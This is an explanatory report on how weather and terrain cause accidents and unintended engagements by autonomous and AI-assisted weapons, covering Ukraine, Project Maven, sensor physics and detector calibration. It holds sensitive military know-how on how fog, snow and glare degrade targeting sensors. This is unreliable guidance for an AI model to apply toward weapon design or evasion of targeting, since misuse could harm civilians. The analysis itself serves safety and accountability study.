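# Accident risks of autonomous weapons in bad weather and difficult terrain

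## Autonomous weapons, how they act and what counts as an accident

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples include land mines, ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and small drones that search an area for a kind of object their software is trained to recognise. These weapons act on what their sensors detect, so fog, rain, snow, dust, darkness, wind and broken ground can make them miss, hit the wrong thing, lose their way or crash.

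These accidents differ from harm that an army causes on purpose or that an enemy causes by interfering with a weapon. In war, it is often hard to tell which of the three has happened.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years, yet the term still has no settled meaning, as the legal and policy journal Just Security noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Two definitions with nearly the same wording come up often.

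The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as those that "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", where "engage" means to apply force. Once activated, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular person or object it hits, or the exact time and place. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

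Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but the directive excludes them from its scope. A weapon that fires by itself is still autonomous even if an operator is watching and ready to cancel the firing.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot elsewhere watches the video, picks the target and steers. If rain blocks the video, the pilot notices and can call off the attack.

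Last-mile autonomy lies between the two. It is software that steers a drone through the final part of an attack on a target a person has chosen. *AI drones in Ukraine*, from the Kyiv Independent, describes how a pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still holds. The drone then keeps heading for that object even if jamming cuts the link. The ICRC's view is that "locking on" to a target someone has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous. The directive classes such weapons as "semi-autonomous", provided that an operator selects the individual target or a specific group of targets. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

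The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is uncertain whether the drones may go on to hunt for single tanks. The directive also classes munitions that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous. Their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. If wind or a navigation error carries such a munition off course, its seeker may switch on over something else, and the munition may then hit a target that no person chose. Weather and terrain can therefore cause accidents with semi-autonomous weapons as well as fully autonomous ones.

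The choices armed forces make matter as much as the hardware. The Altius drone, from the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator must still make the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites.

### The steps of an attack

A small drone that soldiers send to search a few square kilometres for armoured vehicles, for example, attacks in six steps. An error in an early step carries over into the later ones.

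1. The drone senses its surroundings, usually with a video camera and sometimes with a heat camera, radar or laser rangefinder as well. Fog, rain, snow, dust and darkness can weaken or block what these instruments receive.
2. It finds its position. Where satellite navigation does not work, it can compare the ground below with stored images (terrain matching) or estimate its position from speed, heading and time since the last known point (dead reckoning). Fresh snow can make the ground look unlike the stored images, and wind adds to the error of the estimate.
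3. It moves along its route. Gusts, ice, cold batteries, trees, cables and buildings can slow it, push it aside or bring it down.
4. It recognises a target by matching the camera picture to the target profile. Shadows, tree cover, mud or snow can hide a real target or make a harmless object resemble one.
5. It decides, in the limited sense that software checks whether the match is good enough and whether conditions such as the boundary of the search area hold. Poor visibility can push the score for a real target too low or leave the score for a false one too high. The ICRC objects to the word "decision" here, since the people who launch the weapon have decided on the attack and answer for it.
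6. It strikes or aborts. A gust or an obstacle can divert the final dive, and low cloud or foliage can hide the bystanders who would have been a reason to break off.

In last-mile autonomy a person recognises the target and decides to attack it, and the software does the rest.

The fourth step leaves little time for checks. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers and describes the position at about the end of 2024. It put the range of onboard target recognition at about one kilometre on average in combat and up to two in optimal conditions. In May 2025, one Ukrainian developer said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets even at 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers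 that distance in 18 seconds, and any haze that shortens the recognition range leaves the software or a supervisor less time to check the target.

A test in western Ukraine shows how a fault at one step affects later steps. A reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which had to find the car using its own camera. The Kyiv Independent reported that light rain blurred the camera shortly after launch, and the D4 flew off course for about twenty minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and reached the car. This single demonstration over a training field shows that light rain can send an autonomous drone off course, but not how often this happens.

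### What is in use at the end of 2026

Autonomous weapons, broadly defined, have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. The ICRC lists others already in use, including close-in defences that shoot at incoming missiles, active protection systems that do the same for vehicles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent and with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the exception, and their consequences led states to restrict them and to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty.

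Small drones have brought autonomy into places where people live. By October 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were routinely using last-mile autonomy, according to the Hindustan Times in *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, had judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month the ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry maintains that a person decides when to use the technology.

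CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, which makes its appeal easy to understand. These figures come largely from interviews with the people who make and fly the drones, and they do not separate good weather from bad.

There are far fewer documented cases of drones that choose their own targets. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts therefore called it autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. In February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets on its own. The Insider reported in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* that the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, which killed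 three people, caused the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

Autonomous weapons may be used more often than the few documented cases suggest. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. They were reportedly launched in test groups of two to six. That rate would mean roughly 900 to 1,500 launches a month. If the reports are right, the public record covers only a small fraction of what these drones have hit and cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

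As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports of the United States using fully autonomous weapons offensively. A month earlier, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. The article also disclosed a revised US targeting doctrine, according to which the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

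### Accidents and unintended engagements

Weapons are meant to do harm, so harm alone does not make an event an accident. In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) defines an accident as a failure that harms people the users did not mean to harm, or that does harm at a time or place they did not intend. Failure is broader and covers any loss of intended function, so a drone that ices up and falls into an empty field has failed without causing an accident.

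An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the weapon's users did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement may hurt no one, as when a drone destroys an empty tractor instead of a tank. An accident can also kill people without being an unintended engagement, for example if a drone clips a power line and falls on a family's house.

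Both the directive and UNIDIR list the causes of failure broadly, with jamming and decoys beside coding errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Isolating the role of weather and terrain means separating these causes. Suppose that a drone destroys a civilian bus. Low sun and dust may have made the bus look like a troop carrier to the software, which is a natural cause. Or an enemy jammer may have cut off satellite navigation, so that the drone drifted out of its search area and over the road. The enemy may also have deceived the drone with false position signals or a decoy near the bus. In all these cases the users meant to hit something else. If they sent the drone to attack traffic, there was no accident, since the weapon did what they wanted. If they believed, from a report several days old, that only military vehicles used the road, the drone worked as designed and the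 intelligence was wrong.

Natural conditions can cause errors even when they don't blind a sensor. The software may misread a perfectly sharp picture because the scene differs from those it was trained on. Engineers call this difference between training conditions and conditions in use "distribution shift". For example, a phone app trained to name trees from summer photographs will do badly in January, when the leaves it relied on have gone. The app isn't broken, but it may give a wrong name as readily as a right one.

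Small attack drones have the same problem. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that the software will run on cheap chips, and CSIS found that these models need continual updates with new battlefield data to stay accurate. Much of Ukraine's image data comes from cheap analogue cameras. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* that a Ukrainian drone expert judged that the software in recovered Russian drones had been trained in virtual reality. Such a drone would have no training for any weather or ground cover that the simulation left out.

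### Why causes are hard to tell apart

An accident can have more than one cause. Drones rely on onboard software largely because jamming cuts their radio links, so the software is often in charge when a shadow or a shower disturbs the camera. Without jamming, a pilot might have corrected the course, and in clear weather the software might have held it, so neither jamming nor weather alone fully explains such a crash. UNIDIR adds that the parts of a complex system share so many connections that it may be unclear which of them went wrong.

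The evidence is also poor. An attack drone that works destroys itself, and the wreck often lies where the other side cannot reach it. It can be hard to tell even whether a drone chose its own target. Ukrainian specialists noticed that certain Russian drones had no antennas for remote control, but this alone proved little because, as Rzeczpospolita pointed out, a drone can also fly a pre-set route. The specialists needed the code on the onboard computer, which they could read because the Russians had not encrypted it. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software to stop Russia from copying it, and that would hamper an outside investigator just as much. The code reveals what a drone was trained to attack, but investigators would need a surviving recording to see what the camera saw in the last seconds before impact. The armed forces also have reason to describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction,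 or a malfunction as the enemy's doing.

In many cases, therefore, the cause has to be left undetermined. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Shadow is one possible explanation, because older tracking software follows a patch of pixels, and the Ukrainian developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that shadows and treelines can make it lose the target. A weak algorithm or a damaged camera could also have caused the swerve. The Institute for the Study of War described the footage but gave no cause, and the video alone is not enough to establish one.

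## What fog, rain, snow, dust and darkness do to sensors

Autonomous weapons rely mainly on video cameras, thermal cameras, lidar and radar. Each works at its own wavelengths, which largely determine what weather impairs it. Most measurements of these effects come from research on self-driving cars, which usually tests sensors over tens of metres, whereas an attack drone may have to recognise a vehicle from 500 metres.

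### Cameras

A video camera records the visible light that objects reflect. Fog, dust and smoke scatter some of that light out of the line of sight. They also scatter daylight into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the picture. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes, use the standard formula for the brightness I that reaches the camera:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βR)

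J is the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, R the range and β a coefficient that rises with the density of the fog. At a given range the veil A·(1 − t) is the same for a vehicle and for the grass beside it, so it cancels out when one brightness is subtracted from the other. What remains is the original difference multiplied by t. Contrast therefore falls with range as

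C = C0·exp(−βR)

where C0 is the contrast in clear air. The coefficient follows from the visibility V, the distance at which only 2 percent of the contrast is left. Since exp(−3.9) is about 0.02, β ≈ 3.9/V. At a visibility of 500 metres β is 0.0078 per metre, so the exponent at 200 metres is −1.56 and about 21 percent of the contrast remains.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 15 m | at 200 m | at 500 m |
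|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 56% | under 0.1% | practically none |
| 500 m | 89% | 21% | 2% |
| 2 km | 97% | 68% | 38% |

Some sources, including Panwar and colleagues, set the threshold at 5 percent, which makes β about 3.0/V. Fog with a visibility of 500 metres under that convention has a visibility of 650 metres under the other. The formula also assumes even fog, but real fog is patchy.

Even thin mist reduces contrast at the ranges that drones need. At 500 metres, the distance Ukraine's defence ministry set for its lock-on tests, a visibility of 2 kilometres removes more than 60 percent of the contrast. Software can stretch what remains, but this also amplifies the camera's noise. Panwar and colleagues found that detectors trained on foggy pictures did better than those given pictures cleaned by "dehazing" software. The usual measures of picture quality also predicted detection poorly,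 so a cleaned picture that looks good to an operator may not help the detector.

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, measured how rain, fog and darkness affected real sensors in an indoor hall in Germany. A white Audi drove towards a camera, a lidar and a radar from 20 metres away. The team repeated the run in dry air, in light and very heavy rain, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres. Detection software gave each camera picture a confidence score for the presence of a car. In daylight, rain changed the score little, but fog lowered it sharply until the car was close. When the hall was dark except for the car's own lights, the software often missed the car, although nearly half of its training data came from night scenes. Night pictures were also the blurriest, possibly because the camera used a longer exposure.

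Contrast across the whole picture was highest in daytime fog, because at that site the fog spread the brightness over a wider range. A drone that checked its camera by overall contrast alone would therefore have rated the foggy pictures best.

Rain does more harm once it sits on the lens. Sezgin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which detection worsened as drops built up on a windscreen. In the Ukrainian test of the D4, even light rain blurred the camera. Cold adds condensation and ice. Soldiers and manufacturers in RBC-Ukraine's *Зима на фронте*, an article about winter at the front, say humid air near 0°C is often worse for equipment than hard frost because it leaves ice on cameras. Heated optics help, but on a small drone they draw power from a battery that the cold has already weakened. *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026) describes a Ukrainian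 interceptor drone whose camera froze in flight, ruining the mission.

Too much light also causes problems for cameras. A low sun shining into the lens saturates part of the picture and spreads a haze over the rest, and its long shadows change the outlines of objects. Bright snow makes an automatic camera shorten its exposure, so a dark vehicle becomes a silhouette. Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance software has had difficulty with glare and fog.

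### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, typically at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, so it needs no daylight. Smoke and haze consist mostly of particles much smaller than these wavelengths, so thermal radiation passes through them better than visible light does. Fog is harder to see through because its droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres, according to Panwar and colleagues, a range that includes the thermal wavelengths. A thermal camera may therefore work well in thin fog with small droplets and fail in dense fog or cloud.

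Accounts from Ukraine conflict on how well thermal cameras see through fog and cloud. The journalist David Axe writes in *Росіяни втратили головну перевагу на фронті* that thermal cameras on Ukraine's Dart drones can see through fog. Sergeant Dmytro Zhluktenko, who led a reconnaissance drone team near Pokrovsk in 2025, describes autumn cloud too dense for thermal or infrared cameras in UNIAN's *Якби у нас були безлімітні дрони, ми б воювали цілодобово*. In a fuller version of his account, in Dnes.bg's *Украйна се нуждае от нещо повече от дронове, за да спре Русия*, the cloud built up 100 to 300 metres above the ground and kept his drones from flying on many days.

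Both may be right. Zhluktenko's drones fly high and have to look down through the whole fog layer, while an attack drone close to its target looks through much less of it. But these are recollections without measured visibility or range, so they do not show how dense fog has to be before a thermal camera fails.

Thermal cameras can also fail in clear air. Steel and soil warm and cool at different rates, so a parked truck that is colder than the ground at dawn may be warmer by noon. At some point in the morning, and again towards evening, the two are equally warm. During this period, called thermal crossover, the truck can fade from the picture. Long spells of rain or overcast have a similar effect, because without sunshine everything drifts towards air temperature. A running engine still stands out, so a cold military truck may disappear while a civilian car that has just parked beside it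 stays bright.

Winter can also make targets easier to find. Wojazer and Vermaak quote a Ukrainian pilot who says that tracks stand out sharply in snow, and note that human bodies are more visible to thermal cameras in the cold. Bare trees also provide less cover. RBC-Ukraine's sources agree that dry frost improves thermal contrast, but add that snowfall or high humidity sharply shortens the range. A farmer leaves tracks and gives off heat just as a soldier does, so easier detection does not make identification safer.

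### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. The light crosses the fog twice, so the echo falls to exp(−2βR) of its clear-air strength, the square of the fraction of contrast a camera keeps. In fog that leaves a camera 21 percent of its contrast at 200 metres, about 4 percent of the clear-air echo comes back. Droplets near the sensor also return echoes, which can be stronger than the target's.

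Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter tested four car lidars in a French fog chamber for *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019). When visibility fell below 40 metres, the lidars' range was well under 25 metres, even for a panel that reflected 90 percent of the light. More laser power extended the range in dense fog but risked overloading the detector in thin fog or clear air. Dust has a similar effect. The paper cites earlier work in which lasers detected a dust cloud but missed the obstacles behind it.

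Ordinary lidars keep only the two or three strongest echoes along each ray, so in fog they can discard the echo from a real object. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with machine-made fog between a lidar and cars parked 10 to 20 metres away. In the hardest condition, where fog cut the cars' echoes to less than 40 percent of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9 percent of rays, compared with 65.8 percent in moderate fog. The lidar in the study recorded the whole returning signal, including the weak echoes, so better software might recover some of the echoes that ordinary lidars discard.

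Rain also degrades lidar, but less than fog does. In the German hall, Sezgin and colleagues counted about 14,000 lidar points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Puddles caused part of the loss in rain by deflecting the laser beams.

Radar, which uses radio waves, is the sensor least affected by fog. The wavelength of a 77-gigahertz car radar is about 4 millimetres, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass almost undisturbed. In the German tests the radar detected the car in every condition, though it recorded the fewest points in heavy rain, perhaps because water had collected on the sensor's cover. Raindrops are large enough to reflect radar, and they produced false detections out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. Radar's main drawback is its coarse picture. It can show that something the size of a truck is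 moving along a road at 40 kilometres an hour, but it may not show whether that is a troop carrier or a bus.

### Combining sensors and choosing between them

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors so that one can make up for another's weakness. It works best when the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss one vehicle in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a hundred. But if dense fog makes each of them miss six in ten, they will mostly miss the same distant vehicles, so together they may still miss more than half.

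Adding radar helps because fog barely affects it. Panwar and colleagues found that radar improved detection by camera and lidar at every fog density they tried. But their simulation did not add fog effects to the radar data, so the result partly reflects the assumption that fog leaves radar unaffected. *ATN3D* (2026) tested two systems that combine lidar with radar. In heavy fog, their detection scores were still 26 to 28 percent lower on average at long range than at short range.

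Wet snow is a harder case because it can cover the camera lens with slush, shorten a thermal camera's range and fill the lidar data with false echoes. The radar may keep tracking an object after the sensors that could have identified it have stopped working. A system that combines data from these sensors therefore has to detect which ones are unreliable. Sezgin and colleagues built a monitor that rates each sensor's performance as good, moderate or poor.

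Small attack drones seldom carry more than one sensor, so they have no second source of data to fuse with the first. Axe reports in *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian Tanks* that most piloted video drones on both sides still carry a simple daylight camera, because thermal cameras cost more. Whoever plans the attack has to choose a sensor that suits the weather before launch.

Software can get that choice wrong too. In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force held DASH-2, an experiment in Las Vegas in which seven teams had two weeks to build AI tools for matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude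 gives the example of a plan that relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud and bad weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones.

The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rates the software as on par with humans in accuracy and says that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible, since human planners also make mistakes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, DASH-3, 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human ones. But that simulation did not fully include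 weather. Staff added it by hand, for example as airfield closures or delays, so the 97 percent figure does not show that the newer tools choose the right sensor for fog.

### Reports of drones hitting vehicles in fog

Fog has greatly affected the war in Ukraine. In late 2025, a senior Ukrainian officer estimated that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk when rain or fog hampered drones, compared with at most 10 in fair weather, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. Reports that AI-guided drones could find vehicles in such weather therefore attracted attention.

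*Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* (Axe, 2025) claims that fog can blind an ordinary piloted drone until other means bring it within about 15 metres of a vehicle, but that AI-assisted drones of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps could pick out the shapes of vehicles in poor visibility. *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (OSINTukraine, 2025) summarises an analysis by the German newspaper Bild of strike videos that the corps had published. Bild found that the software draws boxes around possible targets and the operator approves the attack. A Ukrainian source confirmed that the footage was authentic and preferred to call the technology "advanced computer vision". The summary mentions neither fog nor the type of camera, so it supports the claim that software marked the targets but not the claim that the software outperformed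 a pilot in fog.

In late November 2025, Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps complained that thick fog was severely hampering its aerial reconnaissance, according to *Thick fog hampers defence of Pokrovsk, Ukrainian forces say* (Tyshchenko, 2025). Days later, the corps announced that drones and artillery had knocked out 11 armoured vehicles in fog near Myrnohrad. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's drones finally beat the fog* lists AI, ground robots and radio intercepts as possible explanations, but says the method is unclear. One tank had become stuck in an anti-tank ditch, which may have made the column easier to find.

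Other units reported similar successes without AI. UNIAN's *ЗСУ знайшли спосіб відбивати атаки ворога в густому тумані* reports that the 93rd Brigade credited ground robots, which spotted Russian columns for piloted drones to attack. Adevărul's *Echipajele ucrainene de drone „afumă” tancurile rusești în ascunzătorile lor* describes how crews also added thermal cameras and located vehicles by their radio traffic.

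The best-documented case from 2026 is the fighting of 13 November, when Russian columns advanced towards Kramatorsk under fog. Ukraine's 1st Assault Regiment reported that its Dart drones had hit ten vehicles and 30 soldiers. Axe, who wrote two accounts of the day, attributes the hits to thermal cameras and does not mention AI. His accounts differ on which column the Darts struck. In one, they hit the force heading for Hruzke. The other, *Росіяни не встигають дійти до фронту*, places the strike near Razine and says that the Azov corps destroyed the Hruzke column, "probably" with thermal drones. By one observer's count, fog halved Ukrainian drone flights that day.

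Drones did hit vehicles in fog, but it is much less certain that recognition software made the difference. The claims come mostly from the units involved, which publish their hits and not their misses. None of the reports gives the visibility, the range at which the software locked on or the number of failed attempts. The contrast formula also shows that such hits do not require exceptional software. At a visibility of 100 metres, 56 percent of the contrast remains at 15 metres, enough for a pilot or a simple program to make out a vehicle once a robot or radio intercept has led the drone there. Software may still do better than a pilot in thicker fog, because it works on the picture before a weak video link degrades it. However, The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports a warning from developers that the software behaves differently depending on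 weather and visibility.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers those last 15 metres in about half a second. If the vehicle that emerges from the fog is an ambulance, neither a pilot nor a supervisor is likely to react in time.

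## Mistaking targets in unfamiliar conditions

A drone with a dry lens and a clear view can still attack the wrong target because of distribution shift. Snow, leaves, shadows or an unusual viewing angle can make a scene look quite unlike the images used to train the software. The software may then miss a tank or mistake a tractor for one, and its output may not show that conditions have changed.

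### From pixels to an attack

The recognition software on a drone is usually an image detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in a picture, such as armoured vehicles, and labels them.

1. The camera delivers a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels consists of about 1.2 million of them, for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel.
2. The network passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies neighbouring numbers by stored weights and adds up the results. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to combinations such as a long barrel above a row of wheels. During training, a program adjusted the weights until the output matched the labels that people had given to thousands of example pictures.
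3. For each of many candidate places in the picture, the network produces four numbers that fix the position of a box, and a raw value for each kind of object it has a label for.
4. A formula turns the raw values into a confidence score between 0 and 1.
5. The software drops every box with a score below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap. In an autonomous weapon, a remaining box that meets the other conditions, such as lying inside the search area, sets off the attack.

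Developers choose the threshold, usually by trying several on test pictures. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also lets through more false alarms. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested software that finds missing people in drone pictures. For each detector, it used the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms in clear daylight. These thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.99, so a score of 0.9 can mean quite different things in different software.

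Weather and terrain change the numbers in the first step, which affects every later step. Snow covers the edges of a tank's turret and makes a dark tank pale, so it stands out less against pale ground. Foliage breaks up its outline. A long shadow adds edges that belong to no object, and can merge with a car to form one larger shape. A tank's tracks, turret and gun are visible from the side, but from directly above it looks like little more than a rectangle with a line. Low cloud can force a drone to fly lower than usual, where its camera records vehicles from an angle that its training pictures did not cover.

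Camouflage has similar effects, but soldiers apply it on purpose, so a target missed because of netting is not a weather accident. If a target is missed because snow has settled on its camouflage net, the weather and the enemy are both causes. Camouflage is also common. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage, according to an article carried by Air Force Times.

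### Why the score can stay high when the answer is wrong

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a detector is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, explains that researchers usually study calibration in conditions like those in the training data, and that it is often poor in other conditions. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ between kinds and sizes of object. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that some detectors that locate objects in three dimensions are overconfident even in familiar conditions.

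Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Many detectors compute the score for a label k with a formula called softmax:

score(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

where z_1 to z_n are the raw values for the n labels. Suppose that a detector has three labels: armoured vehicle, truck and background. A tank in plain view gets raw values of 4, 1 and 0, which makes its score as an armoured vehicle 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 94 percent. A snow-covered tractor matches every label less well and gets 2, −1 and −2. Its score as an armoured vehicle is also 94 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw values, and these are the same. Other detectors convert each raw value separately with 1/(1 + exp(−z)). They would give the tank 98 percent and the tractor 88 percent, which would still pass many thresholds. Training can teach a detector to treat such tractors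 as background, but only if the training pictures include some.

The model may also rely on the wrong features. If nearly every tank in the training pictures stood on churned mud, mud may raise the score for "tank", and a harvester in a muddy field would score higher too. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes confident mistakes to such accidental patterns, and argues that a change of conditions mainly alters the fine detail in a picture. Falling snow and rain on a lens both alter this detail.

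The best-known military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, experimental software first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The software was correct about 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

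The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, and Simpson did not mention weather. The test therefore doesn't show what snow or fog would do, or which of the three changes reduced accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy in real conditions, which could be misread as meaning bad weather or combat. The test does show why a confidence threshold gives little protection once calibration has failed. Most thresholds would have allowed an attack at 90 percent confidence, while almost any sensible one would have blocked it if the software had reported 25 percent.

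### Project Maven, from desert to snow

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, has the longest public record of military recognition software being moved from one climate to another. It began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video and later expanded to satellite pictures. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because people approve the targets that the software proposes.

The most widely quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. As Air Force Times restates them, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Other summaries of the Bloomberg report apply the 60 and 84 percent figures specifically to tanks and the drop below 30 percent to snow. The figures are nearly three years old and do not separate missed targets from false positives.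 The 84 percent figure also does not measure how well people perform in snow, so the gap between people and software in bad weather remains unknown.

Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter behind the 2024 article, told The Wire China in June 2026 that software that had become good enough in the desert was only 30 percent accurate or less in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, it failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from those that had lost their turrets. Its detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The Maven team then collected new satellite pictures, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the software. Scores began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure and says the work took time.

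The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), has a similar comparison, with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines. It also reports that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan the following year. According to the review, long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed.

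Maven has also outperformed people. The Economist describes a video feed on which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of an imminent US drone strike. The software found the man in less than a second on the same footage. Such speed could save lives where the software is reliable, but it can also encourage people to stop checking. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession.

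Results from Maven do not carry over directly to weapons, because a large system can use powerful computers and several kinds of intelligence, while a small drone has one camera and a cheap chip. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the United States is developing. She attributes this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different craft. She also told The Wire China that on a boat with a single camera, one drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking.

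### Recent measurements in fog, glare and darkness

Researchers outside the armed forces have measured the effect of weather on detectors more precisely, mostly by adding simulated weather to pictures taken in clear conditions. This lets them compare the same scene in different weather, but simulated fog or rain may lack features of real fog or rain.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten densities of fog to videos of small drones filmed from the ground. They measured the detector YOLOv5m by its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects, makes fewer false detections and draws boxes around objects more accurately. The score fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.373 in the lightest fog and 0.022 in the densest. The detector found 92 percent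 of the drones in clear air and 38 percent in the third-lightest fog. False detections made up a growing share of all detections as the fog thickened.

The fog in this study was densest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were, and did not depend on real distance, so its densities can't be converted into metres of visibility. When the fog was spread evenly, the score fell less, from 0.492 in the lightest fog to 0.114 in the densest. A drone against a plain sky also has little contrast even without fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite an earlier method, WARLearn, whose performance held steady over the same range of fog settings when detecting everyday objects in busy scenes.

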